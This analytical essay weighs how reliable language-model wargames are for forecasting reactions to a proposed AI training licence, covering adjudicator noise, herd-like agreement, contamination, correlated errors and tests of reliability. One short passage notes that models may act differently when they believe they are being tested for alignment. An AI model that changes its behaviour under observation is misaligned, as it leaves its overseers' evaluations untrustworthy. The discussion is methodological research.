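For example, a player claims a 60% chance of success. The formula sets a target of (100 − 60)/5 + 1, or 9, and adds a bonus of 2 because the player listed more arguments for success than against. The roll is 10, and the bonus raises it to 12, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set a target of 12 with no bonus, so the same roll of 10 failed.

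Epstein then had two of the models rule on everything again.

| Adjudicator | Outcomes changed on a second run, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed on a second run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when one model replaced the other than when the same model ran twice, and nine games are too few to be sure that the difference is real. A designer should therefore worry more about how much freedom the adjudicator has than about which model to use.

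A sponsor who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes. The panel reversed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose only from 271 to 279.

Some conclusions are much more fragile than others. The original exercise found that the next generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work. This finding depended on 15 rulings and appeared in six of the nine games under the formula, but in all nine under the panel. Whenever a single model made the rulings a second time, the count also changed. If each ruling independently had a 15% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of the 15 would change would be 1 − 0.85^15, or 91%. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run, and a second run removed it from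 only one game.

A formula removes this noise but has built-in assumptions. Epstein's formula accepts the players' odds as stated and gives higher odds to players who list more arguments in their favour. On average it gave actions a 74% chance of success, while the players had claimed 59%. The panel gave no useful warning of problems either. The spread of its members' estimates was almost unrelated to whether the panel disagreed with the formula (a correlation of 0.02). Members could abstain when unsure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings.

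Running an adjudicator twice also can't detect a bias that affects every run the same way. Solopova and colleagues cite research finding that language models lean left politically, which can affect which claims they rate as credible. An adjudicator with this leaning might favor a regulator's estimate of compliance costs over a company's in every run. Epstein had no correct answers or human adjudicators for comparison, so the results show which methods are stable, not which are accurate.

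The designer of the licence game could write down the few rulings that matter most, such as whether a relocated developer can buy chips, and play the game under each plausible answer. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) goes further and puts the rules into code, because a persuasive player can argue with rules written in ordinary language. A model translates each player's words into a permitted move, and a log records the translations. But code can't rule on moves that nobody foresaw, which are often the ones a drafter most wants to discover.

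### Drift towards agreement

Model agents tend to agree too easily. Lamparth and colleagues observed unnaturally harmonious discussions, and *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation of the discussion site Reddit in which agents followed an early like or dislike more than people do. In a licence game, one developer's agent might ask for a threshold of 10^26, the next might find that request reasonable, and by the third round the industry would have a common position, which the real companies never reached on SB 1047.

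Agreement among similar agents is weak evidence. If n forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents. Pozniak and Sania warn of the same problem between institutions, since ministries and allies that rely on the same models may fail together. If Senate staff, the White House and a campaign group all used one model to simulate reactions to the licence, three matching forecasts would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

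The designer can record each agent's position privately before and after the discussion, use models from different companies, and give each agent a limit it can't go beyond. Telling agents to disagree is a poor remedy, because the disagreement then comes from the instruction. Agreement can also be realistic, as when six companies signed the White House accord. The designer has to compare simulated positions with real ones from past cases to know how much agreement to expect.

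### Replaying past cases

Testing a simulation on past cases raises the problem of contamination again. Larooij and Törnberg warn that contamination can be mistaken for a result of the agents' interactions. A model playing Newsom has probably read both the news of the SB 1047 veto and the message explaining it, so a correct "prediction" of the veto would be little evidence of how the model would respond to a new bill.

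Green disguised the names in old conflicts, which worked well enough with students. But a language model would probably recognise a Californian bill on AI models costing more than $100 million even if the designer changed its name. The designer could test the model on each case and discard those whose outcomes it can recall, but GPT-4o could recall almost every Federal Reserve meeting in Kazinnik and Sinclair's study, so this filter would have removed nearly all of them.

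A better test is to change the bill. The designer could remove the clauses that Anthropic objected to in July 2024 and check whether the simulated Anthropic still makes the same objections. If it does, it is repeating memorized objections. It would be encouraging if the objections stopped, but nobody could check the simulated Anthropic's new position because no real company ever faced the altered bill.

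The best remedy is to test the simulation on events that happened after the model's training ended. For a model trained up to August 2026, those would include the White House accord and that autumn's federal proposals, but a simulated company that agreed to everything would pass that test. Pozniak and Sania note that test items leak into training data and that developers keep updating their models, so new cases don't stay unseen for long and one good result isn't enough.

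### When the actors learn of the game

A forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of relocating if the forecast stays private. A rival state reads any published forecast and prepares subsidies to match, so each 10 points in the forecast adds 5 points to the real chance. Publishing 10% would raise the real chance to 15%. Only a published forecast of 20% would be correct, because it would add 10 points to the original 10%. The people drafting the rule would not know how much a published forecast changes the real chance, and a simulation could only guess.

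If a developer learned that the simulated senators conceded a higher threshold whenever a company threatened to leave, it would have a good reason to make that threat. To prevent this, the organiser could give a sealed copy of the results to a third party and publish it after the real actors have committed themselves. But secrecy would also keep critics from finding mistakes while the drafter can still correct them, and the results may leak, as Anthropic's draft bill did.

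Models can also react to being observed, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. An agent that mistakes a licensing game for a test of its own attitude to safety might accept the licence more readily than the company it represents would. Leaving safety language out of the prompt might help, but an AI safety rule is hard to describe without it.

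### Organisers and the companies behind the models

Organisers usually have a purpose, which can influence the scenario they choose. RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed their exercises to help senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France deal with emerging AI risks. That purpose isn't evidence of bias, but a game that starts with an AI-enabled crisis can't show that such crises are unlikely. A developer could just as easily start its own game with regulation causing a foreign competitor to overtake it.

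An organiser who wants a particular ending can also keep playing until it appears. An ending with a 20% chance in each game has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten games (1 − 0.8^10). The remedy is to publish every run and have the bill's opponents approve the scenario and main rulings beforehand, though they may refuse or insist on a scenario in which little happens. When comparing two versions of a rule, the organiser should also keep everything else the same, as in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026). Such strict control was possible in that study because its game had only three agents, who couldn't communicate.

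The conflict of interest is more direct when a company's own model plays the company or its regulator. The company controls the model's training and could make its simulated self look more cooperative, or the regulator more lenient. It could also do this unintentionally if the training data includes much of what the company has written about itself. Epstein cites a 2024 study which found that models acting as judges prefer their own writing, especially if they are better at recognising it. If Claude wrote Anthropic's shutdown plan in a game and also played the official reviewing it, the plan might pass too easily. The review could instead be too harsh if a company had trained its model to be especially critical of its maker.

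A designer should keep a company's model out of both roles or rotate the models, but every available model comes from a developer with a stake in the rules. The four models on Epstein's panel came from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American training licence would regulate the first three companies and affect how well DeepSeek could compete with them.

### How researchers check their simulations

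Many researchers don't test for such faults. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language models to simulate human behaviour. In fifteen, the only check was whether people or other models found the behaviour believable, or whether the researchers saw a resemblance to a familiar social pattern, which they didn't measure. In sixteen, the researchers made some comparison with data from real people, though four of those used it only as supporting evidence. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that a simulation was accurate enough for its purpose.

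*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that even experienced researchers struggle to say what a believability rating is evidence for. A licence game in which every player sounded like the person it represented, such as Altman or Hawley, would get a high rating even if all the players made the wrong decisions.

Research on foreign policy, the field most relevant to how rival states would react, is especially scarce. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft. Five concerned real-world tasks, including Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan game, and the other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The true number is probably higher, because they screened only titles and abstracts and governments may have secret evaluations.

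Pozniak and Sania recommend testing models on small, well-defined tasks and leaving people to combine the results. For the licence, a model might list each developer's likely objections to a draft, and a drafter could score that list against the developers' actual letters. A model that failed this test would be a poor choice for the full game, but one that passed could still fail when its agents had to negotiate.

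### Requiring a safety case

One strict response would be to bar wargames that use language models from informing policy until their organisers have written a safety case that outsiders can audit. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Railways and nuclear plants have long used them. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) give a reason for such caution in *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames. They argue that because AI could influence large-scale decisions, more research is needed into whether these systems are safe and whether people can explain what they do.

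A safety case for the licence game would concern one decision, such as whether to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The organisers would have to show that no known fault was likely to reverse the answer, and give the auditor the logs needed to replay the games.

Writing a safety case could take longer than the legislature allows. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the one Anthropic wrote about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. It took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. But California amended SB 1047 about three weeks after Anthropic's letter. A safety case can also give false assurance. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had largely assumed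 the aircraft was safe anyway.

The best reply from people who use these games is that the alternatives are no safer. Nobody demands a safety case for an official's hunch or for a wargame with human players. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes human wargames as costly and opaque, and argues that AI would let more people run them and bring in more diverse ideas. Researchers can log every message in a model's game, and a critic can replay the game with a different adjudicator, as Epstein did. Payne argues that understanding the validity and limits of such simulations could make their use in policy more responsible. League and Dawson want a scientific campaign to calibrate the games and their AI players, which would require running a great many games.

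This argument supports running the games more strongly than it supports relying on their results. Defense One (2025) published a useful middle position that AI is fairly sound in wargaming where people can cross-check its output, and riskiest in a new kind of game about a poorly understood problem. A simulated training licence is in the riskiest category. A safety case would add little when the game reveals a loophole, because the drafter can confirm it by reading the bill. But the drafter can't check a claim that 30% of developers would leave that way, so organisers who want that number to influence a vote should have to defend it to an auditor first.

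## How far a simulated reaction should change a forecast

A drafter can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to believe a simulation. The rule combines how likely the drafter thought each reaction was beforehand with how often the simulation predicts each reaction, given the one that actually occurs. Nobody has measured those frequencies for developers' reactions to AI rules, so the example here uses invented numbers.

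Before running the simulation, the drafter thinks one developer has a 50% chance of opposing the training licence, a 35% chance of supporting it if Congress amends it, and a 15% chance of supporting it as written. The simulation returns "support if amended". Suppose its reliability is 60%, meaning that whatever the developer's true reaction is, the simulation returns it 60% of the time and each of the two wrong reactions 20% of the time.

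| True reaction | Chance before | Chance of this result if true | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 29% |
| Supports if amended | 35% | 60% | 0.21 | 62% |
| Supports | 15% | 20% | 0.03 | 9% |

Each product is the chance before times the chance of this result. The products add up to 0.34, which is how often the simulation would return "support if amended" overall. Dividing each product by 0.34 gives the last column.

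With 45% reliability, each wrong answer comes up 27.5% of the time. The products are then 0.1375, 0.1575 and 0.0413, which add up to 0.336, and the chances become 41%, 47% and 12%. With 33% reliability, the same as random guessing among three reactions, the forecast wouldn't change. Support with amendments becomes more likely than opposition once reliability passes about 42%, so a few points of reliability can change whether the drafter prepares to negotiate amendments or respond to opposition.

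### Evidence for 60% or 45%

The best argument for 60% is Green's finding that people acting out a conflict reached the real decision 62% of the time. That finding applies only if people played the roles and the forecast is about a bargain between a few parties. A drafter who used language models has less evidence. In Solopova and colleagues' crisis exercises, the best model matched the students on about 49 of 108 decisions over both rounds, or 45%. The students weren't governments, so applying that rate to a forecast is a guess based on the closest test.

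Even a well-supported 60% accuracy rate gives no reason to change a forecast if the simulation only repeats what the drafter already knew. Suppose the persona contains the developer's letter about an earlier bill, and the simulation always returns the position in that letter. Actors kept their first stance on real AI rules in 10 of 16 cases, so this simulation might well be right 60% of the time. But if the drafter had read the same letter before settling on 50%, 35% and 15%, the forecast should stay the same. The size of any change should depend on how reliable the simulation is among cases that looked the same to the drafter beforehand.

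Language models probably also err more in one direction than the other. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with public comments on regulations proposed by American agencies. They asked each model how a proposed rule should change and split its answer into separate claims. GPT-5 mini recommended modifying the rule in 85.9% of its claims and opposed it in 5.1%. The figures for the real comments were 43.8% and 30.4%. A simulated developer with this bias would often answer "support if amended" when the real one would oppose the licence.

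Here is an invented simulation that leans the same way:

| True reaction | Returns "oppose" | Returns "support if amended" | Returns "support" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Supports if amended | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Supports | 5% | 60% | 35% |

Given the drafter's starting chances, this simulation is right 48% of the time. When it returns "support if amended", the chance of that reaction rises only from 35% to 42%, and opposition is still more likely at 45%. When it returns "oppose", which is rare, the chance of opposition rises from 50% to 86%. An answer that a model rarely gives should therefore change a forecast much more than one it gives often.

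### A hundred runs of one model

Suppose the drafter runs the simulation 100 times, and 60 runs return "support if amended" while 20 return each of the other two reactions. If the runs were independent evidence, each with a 60% chance of returning the developer's true reaction and a 20% chance of returning each of the others, every "support if amended" run would triple the odds of that reaction against opposition, and every opposition run would cancel one of those triplings. With 40 more runs for "support if amended" than for opposition, the odds would be multiplied by 3^40, or about 12 quintillion. That is absurd because the runs aren't independent, since all 100 came from one model reading one briefing. If the briefing leaves out that the developer is short of money, every run lacks that fact.

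The formula that made ten agents with correlated errors worth only about 1.8 independent ones also applies to repeated runs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965. To derive it, suppose each run's error has variance v, and the errors of any two runs have correlation r. The average of n runs then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent runs would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

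m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 runs and r = 0.5, the effective number of runs is 100/50.5, or about two. More runs barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is two in this case.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured r by having seven models each judge ten times whether an answer to a question was correct. On their main set of questions, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Because the models were small and were marking answers rather than role-playing, the 0.5 used for the licence game is only an assumption, though a reasonable one.

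Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because their errors are correlated. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences related to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Forecasting models built by people have the same weakness. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging 28 models of COVID-19 cases reduced error by 34% compared with a simple baseline. Unbiased models with independent errors would have reduced it by 97%.

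However, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) cites a report that one model's errors are largely uncorrelated when a setting makes its answers more random. But the answers still cluster around one answer. Extra runs help identify this most common answer, which can still be wrong.

To estimate r, the drafter needs a set of cases with known outcomes and a count of the correct runs on each. If nearly all the runs are right on some cases and nearly all are wrong on others, r is close to 1. The licence alone isn't enough, because 100 runs on one case show only how often the model's answers differ from one another.

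The safest approach is to treat the whole batch of runs as one source, take its most common answer, and use the reliability measured for that procedure. Counting the batch as two independent sources in Bayes' rule gives only a rough guide, because the formula behind that count describes the variance of an average, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. If two independent sources with 60% reliability both returned "support if amended", the chance of that reaction would rise to 83%. A drafter with 100 runs and r = 0.5 should be wary of going higher.

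### A test that would measure reliability

The test needs rules that are still pending, because telling a model to forget the past doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models more than 470 forecasting questions and told them to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. The models still did better on questions settled before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap, and 33% on politics and geopolitics. A comparison of two models suggests that the gap didn't arise simply because the later questions were harder. On the same questions from late 2024, the model trained on data from those months had a much lower error than the one whose training ended earlier, but the two were about equally accurate on questions that neither could have seen. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later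 events, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the problem.

A prospective test could work as follows:

1. The organisers choose rules by a fixed criterion, such as every bill on frontier developers that gets a committee hearing that year. They count a reintroduced bill once.
2. For each developer, they list and define the possible reactions, including "no public position" and "something else", and set a deadline.
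3. They freeze one dated briefing and give it to every method.
4. Each method assigns a probability to every reaction, and a third party stores the forecasts before the developer has taken a position.
5. After the deadline, two people who haven't seen the forecasts classify what each developer did.

The definitions in the second step need a trial run, because if people can't agree on whether a developer's letter counts as opposition, an accurate forecast can be marked wrong. Le and colleagues report that two annotators working on PolicyCast labelled 90 pairs, each an organisation and a policy, as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, and agreed on only 72%. Where both chose benefit or harm, they agreed on 95%.

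The drafter should test the simulation against a rule that repeats the developer's last stance, the base rate of each reaction, a single prompt that asks for all the reactions together and includes past cases, and people playing the same roles. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also calls for strong baselines without language models, because removing the language model sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. The drafter should record a forecast before and after seeing the results, to check whether the simulation added anything new.

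The Brier score is a suitable measure of forecast accuracy. It is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the true reaction, 0 for the others), so lower is better. If the developer in the example supports the licence once amended, the update from 35% to 62% improves the drafter's score from 0.70 to 0.24. If the developer opposes it, the same update worsens the score from 0.40 to 0.89, so updating on an unreliable simulation can harm a forecast as much as updating on a good one improves it.

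The test needs about 85 independent reactions to have an 80% chance of showing that a simulation with 60% reliability is better than 45%. Reactions to the same bill aren't independent, though. If six developers react to each bill and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the organisers need 2.5 times as many reactions, or about 36 bills. *No Note Is an Island* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese platform Weibo, makes the right kind of comparison by having models and 12 human forecasters answer the same 40 questions from identical materials. But the questions cover only five policy changes, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

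Collecting thirty-six bills might take several legislative sessions, even with state bills included. At Green's estimate of 50 expert hours per conflict, human role-play on all of them would take 1,800 hours, so the organisers might use it on only ten, chosen at random. The test doesn't have to wait for rules to pass, because developers also state positions on bills that later fail. It would not cover relocation, which nobody can observe until a licence exists.

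Tests like this are rare. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) reviewed 106 works on predicting how people respond and found only two that directly scored a forecast meeting the review's conditions. None of the 25 papers on language models did. Until someone runs such a test, an organiser would have no measured reliability to put in the safety case for a licence game. If a joint prompt forecast better than the game, the drafter should leave the game out of the forecast, however reliable it looked on its own.

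### Loopholes, missed reactions and weak wording

The drafter can check some results of a simulation directly, such as the loopholes it finds. Even these uses need a standard for what counts as failure, because any simulation produces something that looks interesting afterwards.

Researchers have developed two good tests for loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, removed later amendments from 32 real regulations and checked whether a model would rediscover the gaps they had closed. After training by trial and error in a simulation of each regulation, the model found 61% of the gaps, and 91% of the strategies it produced matched a known gap. Without that training, the model found 54% when sampled equally often, so the training added fairly little. The model may also have read about some of these loopholes.

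Planting new flaws avoids that problem. In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers edited existing statutes, making small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. The best model of mid-2025 found 10% of the flaws. Current models would probably do much better, but the method is still useful. A lawyer could plant three flaws in a copy of the licence bill before the game. If the players missed all three, their failure to find a real loophole would be no reason to think the bill has none.

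To succeed, the game must also reveal at least one loophole that a lawyer wouldn't find by reading the rule carefully for the same number of hours. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) used analysis alone to identify ways companies might obey the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. For example, a company might add a token human reviewer so that a system arguably no longer counts as autonomous.

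Missing a real reaction that nobody had listed is usually worse than reading a few false ones. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's answers included 38% of the claims that people made about a rule. Combining the answers it gave while playing seven kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or an industry group, increased this to 60%. Only about a fifth of the model's claims matched anything a person had said, so a drafter would read roughly five to find one real objection. The personas helped mostly by producing more claims, which suggests comparing the role-play with an equally long list that the model writes without personas. The drafter should also write a list before the role-play. The role-play was useful only if it produced something that appears in the real comments but in neither list.

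Finding weak wording in a bill requires even less prediction. In Out of Control's *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, tested SB 1047 by playing an ambitious prosecutor. In his scenario, a faulty software update that an AI model had helped to check causes $400 million of damage. The bill's threshold was $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity", and the prosecutor uses that phrase to bring a case. Chilson opposed the bill and chose the scenario to make the bill look dangerous, but this matters little because anyone can read the clause and decide whether the argument works. His method is role thinking, which hardly improved forecasts in Green and Armstrong's experiments, but it can find weak wording without an estimate of how likely such a prosecutor is. The exercise fails if lawyers who haven't seen the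 scenario reject most of the readings it produces.

### The emergency planners

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) is the best account of officials using a language-model simulation. Li, Das and Shirado worked for 16 months with five people responsible for emergency planning and communication at a university. The researchers first simulated how false rumours spread among 100 students during a lockdown. The planners doubted the simulation's value because they couldn't compare the results with anything real, so the researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, an annual event that the planners could watch.

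Mistakes in the early versions were useful. When all the simulated students walked at the same speed, a planner asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that students would look for their families, and when the researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025, relatives and friends made up more than half the crowd. The planners judged that routine departures in the final version, which had about 13,000 agents, matched what they saw every year, and only then used it to explore bomb threats and severe weather.

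In the simulation, moving the volunteer coordinators hardly changed the evacuation time, while opening one more exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The proposed exit went to a feasibility review, and the planners adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and new guidance for coordinators. These decisions show that the planners found the simulation useful, but the study didn't test the changes in an emergency or a drill, so we don't know whether they make anyone safer. Comparing drills with and without the new guidance could show if it fails.

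A training licence is a harder case. The researchers think such simulations suit recurring situations that officials can observe and whose procedures those same officials can change, and they name national security strategy as a poor fit. A drafter could still follow the same steps, first simulating something checkable, such as developers' letters on a state bill, and then asking former company staff what looks wrong. To test whether the simulation draws out more than an interview would, the drafter could show it to half the former staff, interview the rest without it, and count the corrections from each group that documents later confirm.

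### Testing a proposal by writing a scenario

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a method that needs no players. Anyone with a proposal writes a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each actor has done everything that serves its interests. Vague proposals fail early because their supporters can't say what anyone would do. Other proposals turn out to depend on somebody ignoring an obvious incentive.

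The group gives a persuasive example. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause in its next scenario, then realised that neither could use existing technology to check whether the other was complying. It went back and added an urgent programme to develop technology for checking compliance. A story about the training licence might expose a similar gap in the first month, when applications arrive and the regulator has nobody qualified to read the shutdown plans.

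The group admits that a detailed story can make its writer overconfident and too attached to one version of the future. It also treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement, which a bad policy could still meet. Asking whether every actor is following its incentives also works less well for governments, because their incentives aren't always stable. Before the American government reversed its decision on Nvidia's H20 chip, a scenario writer could have found either the original decision or the reversal implausible.

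To test the method, an organiser could give several teams the same flawed proposal and have half write a scenario and half write an ordinary policy memo in the same amount of time. If independent reviewers found that both groups caught the same flaws, the scenario would have added nothing. Each writer should also estimate the proposal's chance of success before and after writing. If the estimates rise even for proposals with planted flaws, the method is producing false confidence.

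The group has since published its own plan, *AI 2040*, which Lawfare calls a policy roadmap. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Critics could apply the group's own method to the plan by listing every company and government that has to cooperate and writing a scenario in which one of them refuses.
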